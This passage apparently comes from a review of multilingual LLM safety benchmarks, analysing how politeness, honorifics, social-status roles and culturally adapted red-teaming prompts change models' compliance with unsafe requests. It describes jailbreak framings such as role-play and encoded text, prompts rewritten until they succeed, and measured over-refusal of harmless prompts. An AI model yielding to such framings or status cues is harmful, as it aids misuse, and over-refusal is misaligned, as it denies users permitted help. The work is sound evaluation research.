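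GPT-4's results are even harder to attribute to politeness, because the experiment used only a few templates for each level. If eight equally polite wordings produced scores with a standard deviation of 0.84 points, the best and worst would differ by about 2.4 points on average, which is the whole range of GPT-4's scores.

The claim that the best politeness level depends on the language has a similar weakness. If politeness had no effect and chance picked the highest-scoring level in each language, all three languages would share a best level only once in 64 tries. Three different "best" levels are therefore weak evidence of a cultural difference. The knowledge tests also differed: MMLU for English, C-Eval for Chinese and JMMLU for Japanese. A prompt that helps with one set of questions might not help with another, even in the same language. Level 5 in English also has no fixed relation to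 level 5 in Japanese, because people ranked the prompts within each language.

*Should We Respect LLMs?* also measured stereotyping, but its scores are hard to interpret because a refusal lowers the bias score just as an unbiased answer would. Suppose a model answers 100 polite questions and 30 of the answers are stereotyped. When asked the same questions rudely, it refuses 40 and gives stereotyped answers to 18 of the other 60. Its bias score falls from 30% to 18%, although 30% of the answers it gives are stereotyped in both cases. Reporting refusals separately would keep readers from mistaking the lower score for an improvement.

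### Softer requests in Korean

Researchers ran a similar experiment in Korean with 113 multiple-choice questions on ethics and society, taken from the national university entrance exam and mock exams. They added one of five requests to each question. All five begin with 질문에 알맞은 답을 (*jilmune almajeun dabeul*, "the appropriate answer to the question") and differ in how they end. The table shows shortened forms of the researchers' English versions, with results for GPT-4 and for CLOVA X, a model from the Korean company Naver.

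| Ending | Published English | GPT-4 correct | CLOVA X correct | CLOVA X explained its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 골라 (*golla*) | "Choose" | 59.3% | 41.6% | 20.4% |
| 좀 골라 (*jom golla*) | "Please choose" | 58.4% | 43.4% | 30.1% |
| 고르지 않을래? (*goreuji aneullae?*) | "Why don't you choose" | 57.5% | 44.2% | 61.1% |
| 고를 수 있니? (*goreul su inni?*) | "Can you choose" | 55.8% | 44.2% | 66.4% |
| 골라주면 좋겠어 (*gollajumyeon jokesseo*) | "I would appreciate it if you could choose" | 55.8% | 46.9% | 62.8% |

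The five Korean requests become softer, but none contains *-yo*, *-si-* or a *hapsyo* ending. Four are in *hae* and the one ending in 있니 is at the plain level, so all five suit a close friend or someone younger. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about softening but almost none about honorifics. The English column makes the requests seem to rise from blunt to formal. "I would appreciate it" is especially misleading, because 골라주면 좋겠어 is closer to "it'd be nice if you chose".

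The requests also differ in sentence type. The first two are commands, the next two are questions, and the last states a wish. A model could react to any of these changes, or to the literal question of whether it is able to choose an answer. The politeness ranking comes from earlier linguistic work, not from readers' ratings of these sentences. A published example of the fifth prompt uses 고르면 (*goreumyeon*) instead of 골라주면, dropping the auxiliary verb that presents the choice as a favour to the speaker. The English version is the same for both.

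As the requests softened, GPT-4 became slightly less accurate and CLOVA X slightly more accurate, and the researchers reported both trends as statistically significant. But GPT-4 answered 67 questions correctly with the first request and 63 with the fifth, a net loss of four. The evidence for an effect would be strongest if GPT-4 got four questions right only with the first request and none right only with the fifth. Even then, if the request made no difference, all four would favor the same request by chance one time in eight, well above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty.

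CLOVA X answered six more questions correctly, and even that gain would meet the standard only if it still answered correctly every question it had got right before. The trend across all five requests is slightly more informative, but the researchers calculated it from only five percentages. Two smaller models, Mixtral and Solar, showed no consistent trend. Solar scored lowest, at 42.5%, with the second request, which adds only *jom* to the first.

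CLOVA X explained 23 of its 113 answers after the bare command and 71 after the fifth request, a change much too large to dismiss as chance. GPT-4's explanations rose from 97 to 113, while Solar's fell from 95 to 84. Softening can evidently change how much a model writes. This could matter in a safety test, where a longer answer gives the judge more material to label as unsafe.

### Japanese titles

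*The Honorific Effect* (Sato, 2024) reports an experiment that varied only the form of address at the start of a Japanese prompt. The prompt asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Cohere to explain the law of conservation of momentum, and it always ended in *setsumei shite kudasai* ("please explain"). One version had no address, another used the model's name alone, and the other twelve added a title to the name, from the affectionate *-chan* to the reverent *oshishō-sama*. Sato collected 50 answers to each version from each model, 4,200 in all.

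Varying Japanese titles avoids the changes in sentence type that complicate the Korean experiment, but the titles convey more than respect. *Sensei* is used for teachers, doctors and some other professionals, *hakase* for people with a doctorate, *senpai* for someone senior at school or work, and *shishō* for a master of a traditional or martial art. *Chan* suggests a child or a close relationship. If a model gives a longer explanation when the prompt uses *hakase*, it may be responding to the title's meaning, "doctor", rather than to the respect it shows, as a model might if addressed as "Professor" in English.

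Across the six models, *hakase* lengthened answers by an average of 4.9% compared with no address, and *-chan* shortened them by 3.7%. The other eleven forms changed the length by less than 2.5%. Individual answers varied in length by about 15%, so each of these averages has a standard error of roughly 1.2 percentage points. The effects of *hakase* and *-chan* are probably real for this prompt, but most of the others could be due to chance.

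Sato tested two of the titles in two scripts each. *Kun*, a familiar title mostly for boys and young men, shortened answers by 2.4% when written phonetically as くん and by 0.2% when written with the character 君. Sato notes that the character may look slightly more formal, but the spoken word is the same. The 2.2-point gap between the spellings is as large as many of the gaps between different titles.

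The averages also hide differences between models. Adding a form of address made GPT-3.5's answers 9.5% longer and GPT-4's 8.6% shorter. These figures include prompts with the model's name and no title, so some of the change may come from naming the model. Researchers studying titles should compare each title with the name alone as well as with no form of address.

Sato suggests that respectful titles can prompt more advanced explanations. Results from Cohere's Command R+ partly support this. The model mentioned quantum mechanics in 62% of its answers when the prompt used *oshishō-sama*, compared with 42% when it used no title. But it mentioned derivations most often after the casual title 君, in 68% of answers, compared with 36% with no title. Across all six models, 君 also produced the largest rise in mentions of derivations, while *sensei* had little effect on them.

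The number of mistakes did not rise or fall consistently with the respect a title shows either. GPT-3.5 confused the conservation of momentum with the conservation of energy in 50 answers, most often with くん, a title for boys, and *sensei*, a title for teachers, at ten answers each. Sato describes the 50 as 5.6% of 900 answers, but 14 forms with 50 answers each would make 700, or about 7%.

Some respectful titles even made the answers less formal. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually kept to polite *-desu* and *-masu* endings, but it sometimes became chatty and used exclamation marks when the prompt addressed it as *senpai*, *shishō* or *oshishō-sama*. This may be because these titles convey more than respect. Sato sees the change as a shift towards a friendlier way of teaching, but the model may instead have been playing the part of a martial arts master or an older schoolmate.

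An experimenter could isolate the effect of respect by combining each title with both a plain request, *setsumei shite*, and a polite one, *setsumei shite kudasai*. If the polite ending had a similar effect after *-san*, *-kun* and *hakase*, the role suggested by the title would be unlikely to explain that effect. The experiment would also need many more questions, since one physics question cannot show how titles affect models in general.

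### Casual and formal Javanese

Javanese registers differ so much in vocabulary that a model may simply understand one better than the other. Aji and Cohn found that every model they tested did better in casual *ngoko* than in formal *krama* on every task. They found no consistent advantage for either the casual or the formal register in Sundanese and Madurese, two other languages of Indonesia.

| | Javanese | Sundanese | Madurese |
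|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words in the formal data | 3,621 | 3,559 | 4,273 |
| Distinct words in the casual data | 3,756 | 3,590 | 4,592 |
| Words in both | 2,130 | 2,540 | 2,142 |
| Sentence overlap (Jaccard index) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Easier register for the models | casual | no consistent pattern | no consistent pattern |

Madurese registers share slightly less vocabulary than Javanese ones, yet the models had no consistent trouble with formal Madurese, so a large difference in vocabulary is not enough to produce a gap in scores. Aji and Cohn suspect that frequency explains the difference between the languages. *Ngoko* is the everyday form of Javanese and most of the Javanese Wikipedia uses it, while people write formal Sundanese and Madurese more often, including online. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not count how often each register appears in the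 models' training data. The Sundanese Wikipedia is also mainly casual, yet the models did not score consistently better on casual Sundanese.

The low overlap between registers may not be entirely due to register. In the data's example sentence about a battle against the Romans, the formal Javanese version has *perang* ("war") and the casual one has *tarung* ("fight"). In Sundanese, the formal version has *tarung* and the casual one has *perang*. The translators probably chose freely between the two words, as English translators might choose between "battle" and "fight". Comparing two independent translations into *ngoko* would show how much wording varies when the register stays the same. That comparison is needed to tell how much of the difference between *ngoko* and *krama* comes from register.

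These scores also provide narrower evidence than the experiments on requests. Aji and Cohn put passages, questions and sentences from existing Indonesian tests into each register. A sentence about a Roman battle, for example, is not a request and expresses no particular respect for the model. The lower scores in *krama* are therefore evidence about comprehension, not about whether a model becomes more obliging when a user addresses it formally. They are still a warning for safety benchmarks, because a low attack success rate in *krama* could reflect misunderstanding.

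### Status without honorifics

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) measured responses to unsafe requests, but they varied social status through roles instead of honorifics. Language models played the characters in 14 unequal pairs, such as a principal and a teacher, a head chef and a sous chef, or a bishop and a priest. The higher-status character made the unsafe request in half of the comparison, and the lower-status character made it in the other half.

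The researchers first checked that readers noticed the hierarchy. Three annotators judged, on average, that 96.5% of the pairs differed in status. Their agreement was 0.73 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The unsafe requests came from the Do-Not-Answer dataset, and a GPT-5 judge decided whether the second character had complied.

| Model | Complied with lower-status requester | Complied with higher-status requester | Difference |
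|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% | 3.4 points |
| Phi-3-Med | 6.4% | 8.7% | 2.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 2.1 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 2.2 points |

All six models complied more often with the higher-status character. The compliance rate was 29% to 61% higher in relative terms, although the differences look small in percentage points. In the three models that Vijjini and colleagues followed through a conversation, the gap was almost the same after 15 turns as after five.

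The judge agreed with human annotators in 80% of the cases they checked, so its error rate is fairly large for measuring differences of two to four points. Errors spread evenly over both conditions would mostly shrink the gap, but the judge could create a gap if it scored the same answer differently depending on who had asked. The requests also varied in seriousness, and one was for a dirty joke, so a compliant answer was not always dangerous.

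A second difficulty is that reversing the direction of a request changes the model's role as well as the requester's. The model plays the teacher when a principal asks, and the principal when a teacher asks. A model might refuse more often as a principal, whoever is asking, because it associates principals with enforcing rules. Keeping the model in the role of a teacher while the same request comes from a principal, another teacher or a pupil would isolate the effect of the requester's status.

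Even with that improvement, role and grammatical respect would be different manipulations. A role tells the model about the speaker's authority and responsibility, while an honorific shows how the speaker treats the listener, and people usually use respectful forms toward those above them. A Korean principal can more freely use *hae* with a young teacher than the teacher can with the principal. The requests that got more compliance in the role experiment were therefore the ones a Korean speaker could more easily make without honorifics. Someone who treated "high status" and "very polite" as the same condition could predict the effect in the wrong direction.

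The two could vary independently, as in a harmless request to see the attendance register. The comments describe how a Korean reader would probably interpret each version.

| | 출석부 좀 보여 줘 (*chulseokbu jom boyeo jwo*, *hae*) | 출석부 좀 보여 주세요 (*chulseokbu jom boyeo juseyo*, *haeyo* with *-si-*) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal to teacher | familiar, or a little high-handed | ordinary and professional |
| Teacher to principal | startlingly rude, unless they are close | ordinary, perhaps not formal enough in some schools |

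Changing *hae* to *haeyo* has a different social meaning in each row, so the effect of speech level could depend on the roles. An experiment that used only the principal's *hae* request and the teacher's *haeyo* request would look natural, but it could not separate the effect of authority from that of respect. Separating them requires all four versions, including the teacher's rude *hae* request, although that version might make a model doubt that the speaker is really a teacher.

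### Testing speech level on harmful requests

None of these experiments measures how often models refuse harmful requests when only the speech level changes. The in-car test by Jeong and colleagues includes Korean speech levels and harmful questions, but scores them separately. Researchers have found that the style of a harmful request can influence whether a model refuses it, so an effect of speech level is plausible. Its size and direction are unknown and may differ between models, as answer length did in Sato's experiment.

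For Korean, a direct test could use a crossed design, with closely matched requests in *hae* and *haeyo* that keep the same sentence type and add no insults. Harmless requests would show whether over-refusal changes with speech level. A Javanese test would also need to check that the model understands both registers, for example by asking it to summarise harmless passages in each.

If speech level mattered about as much as status did in the role experiment, a test would need about 1,900 independent requests per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting GPT-5's difference (5.2% versus 7.4%) at the 5% significance level. Detecting GPT-4.1's larger difference would take about 840 per condition. Using the same requests at both speech levels could reduce these numbers if the model tends to treat the two versions alike.

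## Matched comparisons of translated and locally adapted safety prompts

Moving a benchmark from English to Korean changes the language of its prompts and sometimes the people, institutions and laws they mention. If the Korean prompts get more unsafe answers than the English ones, the cause may be the language, the local content, or more harmful requests in the Korean set.

Matching helps to separate these causes. Researchers write two prompts with the same harmful intent, often a direct translation and a cultural adaptation, as with the harmless Korean questions about Chase and KakaoBank. Both versions are in Korean and ask for the same kind of help, so a consistent difference in the model's answers must come from a change made in the adaptation.

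A matched pair does not show which part of the adaptation mattered. Replacing Chase with KakaoBank changes one name, but a fuller adaptation might add a Korean identity document and a local regulation. These additions would make the prompt longer and more specific, and could also change its speech level.

### The same requests, translated and adapted

*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) compared 500 directly translated prompts with 500 adapted ones in each of four languages. The requests came from existing English safety datasets and covered 12 categories of harm, such as privacy violations, discrimination and illegal activities. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both versions. To adapt a request, the pipeline replaced its main content, such as the target and method, with empty slots, then filled them with material that experts had collected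 from local news, laws and online communities.

Four open models from Meta, Alibaba, LG and Google, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, answered the prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table gives the average attack success rate across the four models.

| | Korean | Japanese | Thai | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 29.1% | 25.9% | 36.0% | 51.6% |
| Cultural adaptation | 38.2% | 33.8% | 47.8% | 60.1% |
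| Difference | 9.1 points | 7.9 points | 11.8 points | 8.5 points |

The adapted prompts had the higher attack success rate in all 16 combinations of language and model, by an average of 9.3 points. The smallest difference was 2.6 points and the largest 18.6, both in Khmer.

This is good evidence that the adapted prompts were more effective against these models, but it is weaker than 16 out of 16 suggests. The results are not independent, because the four models read the same prompts in each language and one pipeline produced all the adaptations. The paper also gives no confidence intervals. Llama's rise in Korean, from 49.0% to 51.8%, is a net difference of 14 prompts in 500 and could easily be chance.

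The results for individual categories are even less certain. Attack success rose in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and category, and Choi, Lim and Kim interpret the differences between categories as each country's "distinctive risk profile". But each category has only about 42 prompts per language. If the two versions are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly 5 to 10 points in each category, depending on how similarly the four models behave, so another 42 prompts per category could produce quite a different profile.

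### What the realism score measures

Choi, Lim and Kim argue that direct translations differ systematically from what people in each country would really type. Their evidence is a score for cultural realism, which has three parts:

- Plausibility (0 to 5) counts the "yes" answers to five questions, such as whether the method is practical and the people involved fit the situation.
- Taxonomy adherence (0 to 5) measures how well a prompt targets its category of harm. It depends on how many of the category's slots the prompt fills, with required slots making up 80% of the score.
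- Cultural depth (0 to 3) rates how far the prompt depends on local context.

Cultural and linguistic experts agreed on the criteria, but GPT-4.1 assigned all the scores. The paper reports no human scores to compare with them. Each cell below gives the average score for direct translations, then for adapted prompts.

| | Korean | Japanese | Thai | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.22 → 4.80 | 2.84 → 4.37 | 3.08 → 4.26 | 4.49 → 4.88 |
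| Taxonomy adherence | 4.17 → 4.62 | 3.24 → 4.61 | 4.17 → 4.31 | 4.32 → 4.80 |
| Cultural depth | 0.04 → 1.74 | 0.42 → 1.89 | 0.07 → 1.40 | 0.15 → 2.51 |

The rise in cultural depth confirms that the pipeline added local content, but showing that people actually write such prompts would require a comparison with real messages. GPT-4.1 rated the Korean direct translations 4.22 out of 5 for plausibility even though they lacked local detail.

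The taxonomy-adherence scores show a problem with the matching. Direct translations in the Japanese toxic-language category averaged 0.56 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for the adapted prompts. In the sexual-content category, the scores were 1.43 and 4.83. Japanese attack success also rose most in these two categories, by 14.1 and 20.0 points. If GPT-4.1's scores are right, many of the translations barely requested the harm in their category, so they did not share an intent with the adapted prompts.

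That cannot be the whole explanation, because Thai had the largest rise in attack success of the four languages while its taxonomy adherence hardly changed. Korean misinformation prompts were an exception to this rise. The adapted versions scored higher on all three parts of the realism score, but their attack success rate was 15.5 points lower. GPT-4.1's realism scores do not reliably predict whether a prompt will work.

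### Varying language and setting separately

Choi, Lim and Kim compared two kinds of prompt within each language. *ROK-FORTRESS*, by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, also compares results across languages. Its 1,235 tasks concern weapons and explosives, political violence, crime, and leaks of sensitive information. 565 tasks mention nothing specific to a country and have an English and a Korean version. The other 670 refer to particular places or institutions. Native Korean speakers replaced the US references in these tasks with comparable Korean ones while keeping the harmful intent, so each task has four versions, with US or Korean references in either English or Korean.

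The main result is a risk score from 0 to 100 instead of an attack success rate. A refusal scores 0. For any other response, three AI judges answer up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. The most dangerous kinds of content count three times as much as the least dangerous.

Invented risk scores show what the four versions can reveal.

| | US setting | Korean setting |
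|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 36 |
| Korean | 30 | 29 |

Within each column, only the language changes. Switching from English to Korean lowers the score by 10 points in the US setting and by 7 in the Korean setting. Within each row, only the setting changes. Switching from the US to Korea lowers the score by 4 points in English and by 1 point in Korean. The language effect is 3 points smaller in the Korean setting, a difference statisticians call an interaction. A researcher who had only the English prompts about the US and the Korean prompts about Korea would see an 11-point drop and could not tell how much of it came from the language.

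The real results from 14 models mostly went in the same direction. On tasks with no local references, risk scores were lower in Korean than in English for 12 of the 14 models, and the average drop across all 14 was about 10 points. In English prompts, moving from a US to a Korean setting lowered the score in every model. Averaged over both languages, the effect of the setting was about 4 points. Human labels on a sample of 97 tasks also showed a drop in Korean for all five models checked, though the drop was statistically significant for only two.

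The paper's 95% confidence intervals, 9.3 to 11.1 points for language and 3.8 to 5.2 for setting, are probably too narrow. The analysis resampled combinations of task and model as though they were independent, but the fourteen answers to each prompt share its wording, including any quirks introduced by translation.

There is much less evidence for an interaction. The Korean setting significantly weakened the language effect in two models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, after a correction for testing 14 models at once. Scale AI's May 2026 summary of *ROK-FORTRESS* overstates this result by reporting the weakening in "many models".

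*ROK-FORTRESS* and Choi, Lim and Kim share one comparison, between Korean prompts with foreign or generic content and Korean prompts with local content. Local content raised attack success in all four models that Choi, Lim and Kim tested, but lowered the risk score in 11 of the 14 models in *ROK-FORTRESS*.

The studies differ in their models, their scoring and what they count as "adaptation". *ROK-FORTRESS* mostly replaces one name with another and keeps the rest of the request. Choi, Lim and Kim's pipeline rebuilds the request around local material, which can make it more detailed and more clearly harmful. *ROK-FORTRESS* makes a similar point about CAGE, the earlier Korean project that developed the pipeline, and *KSAFE-MM*, a Korean benchmark that includes images, where local content also raised attack success.

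Even replacing a name can change more than the setting, because a model may know less about a Korean facility than about a famous American one and so give a vaguer answer. *ROK-FORTRESS* limits this problem in its information-leak tasks by counting what an answer appears to disclose, whether or not the information is accurate.

### Removing the attack framing

The first results from *ROK-FORTRESS* suggest that models are more cautious in Korean. But most of its prompts put the harmful request inside a framing meant to get past a model's safeguards, such as role-play or encoded text. The prompt writers refined these prompts by testing them on models developed mainly in the United States. A framing refined in English might lose some of its effect in translation, which would make the model look safer in Korean because the attack was weaker.

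The researchers tested this by reducing every task to a direct request of one or two sentences. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the short versions, and people reviewed them. This time the researchers measured compliance, the share of requests the models did not refuse.

| Average effect of moving from English to Korean | Risk score, framed prompts | Compliance, direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-source models | 4.0 points lower | 4.5 points lower |
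| Open-source models | 13.7 points lower | 6.0 points higher |

Without the framing, the five open-source models from outside Korea complied more often in Korean than in English, so their apparent caution in Korean had depended on the framing. The five closed-source models still complied less often in Korean, which fits the researchers' suggestion that these models treat Korean itself as a sign of risk. Among the Korean developers' models, HyperCLOVA X complied 15 points less often in Korean, while two others showed almost no difference.

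Both columns are in points but measure different things, so 4.0 and 4.5 do not show that the effect stayed the same size. Models also complied with only 9.6% of direct requests on average, which leaves little room for a further drop. Neither problem explains why the effect changed direction in the open-source models. The framing is the most likely cause, although the short versions may differ from the originals in other ways, including speech level.

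Extra caution in Korean is not always an improvement, because some models refused up to twice as many of the harmless prompts in Korean as in English. The researchers therefore also compared only the answers that were not refusals, and 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful content in Korean. This suggests that refusals don't fully explain the difference, but a model may answer different requests in each language, so the two sets of answers may no longer be matched.

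### Prompts written for one country

Some harms have no obvious English original to translate. South Korean tenants often pay a large deposit, called *jeonse*, in place of monthly rent, and criminals have developed frauds around it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, use this example to argue that a benchmark should start from each country's own problems. (This is a different team from Choi, Lim and Kim.)

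*XL-SafetyBench* has 5,500 test cases for ten country-language pairs, including South Korea (Korean), Japan (Japanese) and Indonesia (Indonesian). Each country has 450 adversarial prompts and 100 everyday scenarios that contain a hidden cultural mistake. The adversarial prompts cover 50 types of harm, 25 common to all countries and 25 specific to the country. Language models generated the candidate material. Two native speakers per country, each with at least 15 years' residence there, rated it independently, and any item that either of them judged invalid was dropped.

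Across ten leading models, the average attack success rate was 52.8% for South Korea, 47.9% for Japan and 34.5% for the United States. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of language from that of country, since each country has one language and its own prompts. Even within the 25 shared types of harm, the prompts match only by category, so a Korean and an American prompt about phishing may involve different companies, methods and amounts of detail.

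How the prompts were selected further complicates the comparison. An automated system rewrote each request until it succeeded against one of three other models, and the benchmark kept the successful versions. The Korean prompts may therefore be more effective attacks than the American ones, in addition to being in a different language.

For the cultural scenarios, the researchers also varied the prompt language. Models detected the hidden mistake more often in English than in the local language for non-European languages, while the reverse was true for European ones. This is closer to a matched comparison, though it measures cultural awareness rather than resistance to harmful requests.

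*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines translated, adapted and locally written material in one dataset of 45,000 items in 12 languages, including Korean but not Japanese or Javanese. The local material came from websites, forums and social media, with help from native speakers. For the adapted material, software translated English prompts, a language model looked for errors and revised the weaker translations, and people reviewed the results.

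Such a mixture could show whether translated items give different results from local ones, but Ning and colleagues report scores by language and type of harm, not by item origin. GPT-4o, now an old model, had a vulnerability score (higher is worse) of 15.6 in English and 28.2 in Korean. The gap could reflect the language or the material collected for it.

*LinguaSafe* also allows reviewers to make an adapted prompt more harmful than the original, but never less. If some reviewers did so, the adapted prompts would be more severe on average, and a higher rate of unsafe answers would not show that local content was the cause. To compare adapted prompts with translations, an experimenter would need to require equal severity and have it checked by people who don't know which version they are reading.

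### Speech level in the four benchmarks

None of the four papers reports results by speech level. The table summarises how each one treats it in its published instructions.

| | Specified? | Held constant? | Recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi, Lim and Kim | no mention | no stated control | no mention |
| *ROK-FORTRESS* | polite or plain, with no choice between them | within a prompt, for tasks with no local references | not requested in the translation guidelines |
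| *XL-SafetyBench* | not in the annotation criteria, which ask for natural wording | no stated control in those criteria | no field in those criteria |
| *LinguaSafe* | no level given; "register" is one type of translation error | no stated control | no field in the annotation forms |

*ROK-FORTRESS* comes closest to controlling speech level. Its rule against mixing registers applies only within a prompt, so one prompt can be polite and the next plain. The four-step instructions for tasks with local references do not repeat the rule, and the checklist for finished prompts requires only fluent, natural Korean. Scale AI has not released its full internal instructions, which may include more detail.

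Reviewers had to make sure that the direct requests had a "casual, natural tone", but this requirement did not apply to the framed prompts. In Korean, one reviewer might take "casual" to mean *hae* and another might accept *haeyo*. Removing the framing could therefore have lowered the speech level of many Korean prompts, with no equivalent change in English. The researchers have published 791 of the 1,235 tasks, so a Korean speaker could label the speech levels of the framed prompts in that set.

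Published examples show why labels are needed. In Choi, Lim and Kim's illustration, the translated and adapted Korean prompts both end in 써줘 (*sseojwo*, "write it for me"), in the casual *hae* style, while the adapted Japanese prompt ends in *kudasai*, a polite request. One illustration cannot represent thousands of prompts, but if the rest follow the same pattern, any comparison between Korean and Japanese also compares casual requests with polite ones. A comparison between the translated and adapted Korean prompts would not have this problem.

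In *XL-SafetyBench*'s Korean example, the original request ends in the casual 알려줘 (*allyeojwo*, "tell me"), but the finished adversarial prompt is written as an official letter. The published rating criteria cover the original requests but not the rewritten ones, although two native speakers reviewed every final item, according to the paper. A rating of "natural" would not reveal this change in style, because both a casual message and an official letter can be natural Korean.

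One of the six cultural categories in *XL-SafetyBench* covers honorifics, as part of hierarchy and forms of address, and tests whether a model notices a social mistake in a scenario. This does not control how the prompts themselves address the model. *LinguaSafe* has a similar gap. When its reviewers replace a person's name, they must preserve the social status the name implies, but they have no such instruction for verb endings.

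Speech level probably doesn't account for all of Choi, Lim and Kim's Korean result. In the earlier invented example, *hae* and *haeyo* differed by 12 points. With an effect that large, adaptation would have to change the speech level of about three-quarters of the prompts, all in the same direction, to produce a 9.1-point difference. Changing a quarter of them would produce a 3-point difference, which is still large compared with the total effect of setting in *ROK-FORTRESS*, about 4 points.

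### Realism and comparability

Supporters of adaptation argue that a safety test should resemble the requests a model will receive. A Korean fraudster is more likely to ask about *jeonse* than about an American mortgage, and a model that refuses to help with mortgage fraud may still help with *jeonse* fraud. Choi, Lim and Kim go further and call adapted benchmarks "a necessary condition" for valid multilingual evaluation.

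The argument for direct translation is that researchers can explain the results. An adaptation can change the target, amount of detail, severity, length and speech level all at once, so researchers cannot tell which change raised the score. Adapted prompts are also harder to compare across countries because deciding what is "locally comparable" requires judgement. Two experts could reasonably choose different Korean equivalents for the same American agency.

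Choi, Lim and Kim's claim is too strong if it covers every purpose. Measuring how often a model would help Korean criminals requires Korean crimes in the test, and direct translations could badly underestimate the risk. But testing whether safety training in English carries over to Korean requires the same request in both languages, even if it sounds a little foreign in one of them. A translated prompt about Chase is a poor sample of Korean banking questions, but it is a good way to test whether the model responds differently to a question because it is in Korean.

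The four-version design in *ROK-FORTRESS* serves both purposes reasonably well, and researchers could extend it to speech level. Each request would have two English versions, one for each setting, and four Korean versions, with each setting written in both *hae* and *haeyo*, so a hundred requests would give 600 prompts. Researchers could compare translated and adapted Korean prompts at the same speech level, and compare speech levels within the same setting. If they also asked some translators to choose the ending freely, they could count how often moving a request from Chase to KakaoBank changes its speech level.

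## Checks on translated prompts and what they miss about register

Researchers can check a translated benchmark by having people review it, translating it back into English, or running software that scores each translation. All of these methods can catch a prompt that asks for the wrong thing, but they are much less likely to catch a wrong speech level when the request itself is translated correctly.

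The field has no standard practice for checking translated prompts. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025 and names eight that relied solely on automatic translation. One of these is *M-ALERT*, a set of 75,000 prompts by Friedrich and colleagues (2024). Bassani and Sanchez (2024) also used machine translation but had people validate a small part of the output. Deng and colleagues (2024) used manual translation for *MultiJail*, which has 3,150 prompts.

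These are examples, and the review gives no overall rate for human checking. Its form for recording each study had a field for whether the dataset's source was automatic, manual or mixed, but none for who checked the translations. The review's count of 26 studies that used only automated evaluation refers to how they scored models' safety, not how they checked translations.

Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that machine-translated prompts often contain shifts in meaning, grammatical errors and culturally irrelevant content. A Korean prompt can have none of these problems and still use the *hae* speech level when the experimenter wanted *haeyo*. A human translation can also use the wrong speech level if the translator wasn't told which one to use.

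### Translating back into English

In back-translation, a second translator who has not seen the English source translates the finished Korean prompt into English, and the researcher compares the two English texts. This suits researchers who cannot read Korean, and it works well for some errors. If the first translator left out a "not" or wrote 15 for 50, the back-translation will usually contain the same mistake.

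The speech level usually disappears. Here is a natural English translation of each Korean version of "Close the door".

| Korean | Speech level | Contains *-si-* | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 문 닫아 (*mun dada*) | *hae* | no | Close the door. |
| 문 닫아요 (*mun dadayo*) | *haeyo* | no | Close the door. |
| 문 닫으세요 (*mun dadeuseyo*) | *haeyo* | yes | Please close the door. |
| 문 닫으십시오 (*mun dadeusipsio*) | *hapsyo* | yes | Please close the door. |

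The first two prompts differ in speech level but have identical back-translations, and the same is true of the last two. "Please" does not distinguish the levels, and another translator might leave it out, which would make all four back-translations match the English source exactly.

Back-translation can also raise false alarms. The second translator could read 문 닫아요 as "I'm closing the door", because the *haeyo* ending is used for both statements and commands. The researcher would then see a change in meaning even though the first translator had made no mistake.

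When the English is ambiguous, a wrong translation can even look better under this check than a right one. For example, a photographer might ask, "How do I shoot a bird at dusk?" If the translator wrongly chose 쏘다 ("fire at"), the second translator would naturally write "shoot", and the result would match the source word for word. The correct verb, 찍다, would probably come back as "How do I photograph a bird at dusk?", which looks like a change.

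The method would be more useful for checking register if the second translator also described the likely speaker and listener, for example "Close the door (to a close friend or a child)". The researcher could then compare this note with the relationship the experiment specifies. The translator needs to be good at recognizing speech levels for the note to be reliable.

### Automatic quality scores

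Quality estimation uses a model trained on translations that people have scored. Given a new English prompt and its Korean translation, the model predicts the score a person would give. A researcher can score thousands of translated prompts this way, then report the average or discard the worst.

The main limitation is that the model receives the English and the Korean but not the speech level the experimenter assigned. Suppose an experiment mistakenly uses 문 닫아 in both its *hae* condition and its *hapsyo* condition. The sentence is correct only in the *hae* condition, but it gets the same score in both because the model's input is the same. Even if the score were highly sensitive to Korean endings, the researcher could not use it to identify which of the two was the error.

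If the people whose scores trained the model preferred polite translations, the model might give *hae* prompts slightly lower scores. A researcher who discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of the prompts would then remove more from the *hae* condition than from the others, which could create a false difference in refusals, as the careful reviewer's deletions did in the earlier example.

Researchers can test how verb endings affect a particular score by using a few hundred English requests, each with correct Korean translations in *hae*, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, a version that switches level halfway through, and a version with a wrong verb. If the wrong verb lowers the score sharply and the switch of level barely changes it, the score measures only meaning. If the three correct versions receive different average scores, researchers should not use the score to filter prompts.

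*Making Sense of Korean Sentences* (2025) cites *KoSMIC*, a similarity measure for Korean text that Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) designed to reflect honorific distinctions. A similarity measure compares two texts, so using one to check a prompt would require a Korean version already known to be at the right honorific level.

### Ratings by people, and two kinds of agreement

People who read both languages can judge a translation directly. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from such readers to check training data and a benchmark for safety classifiers, models that label prompts and answers as harmful or safe. The benchmark has 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages, including Korean and Japanese. GPT-4o translated the English originals, criticised its own drafts and revised them. The researchers copied the safety labels from the English, so any translation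 that changed whether a text was harmful would have the wrong label.

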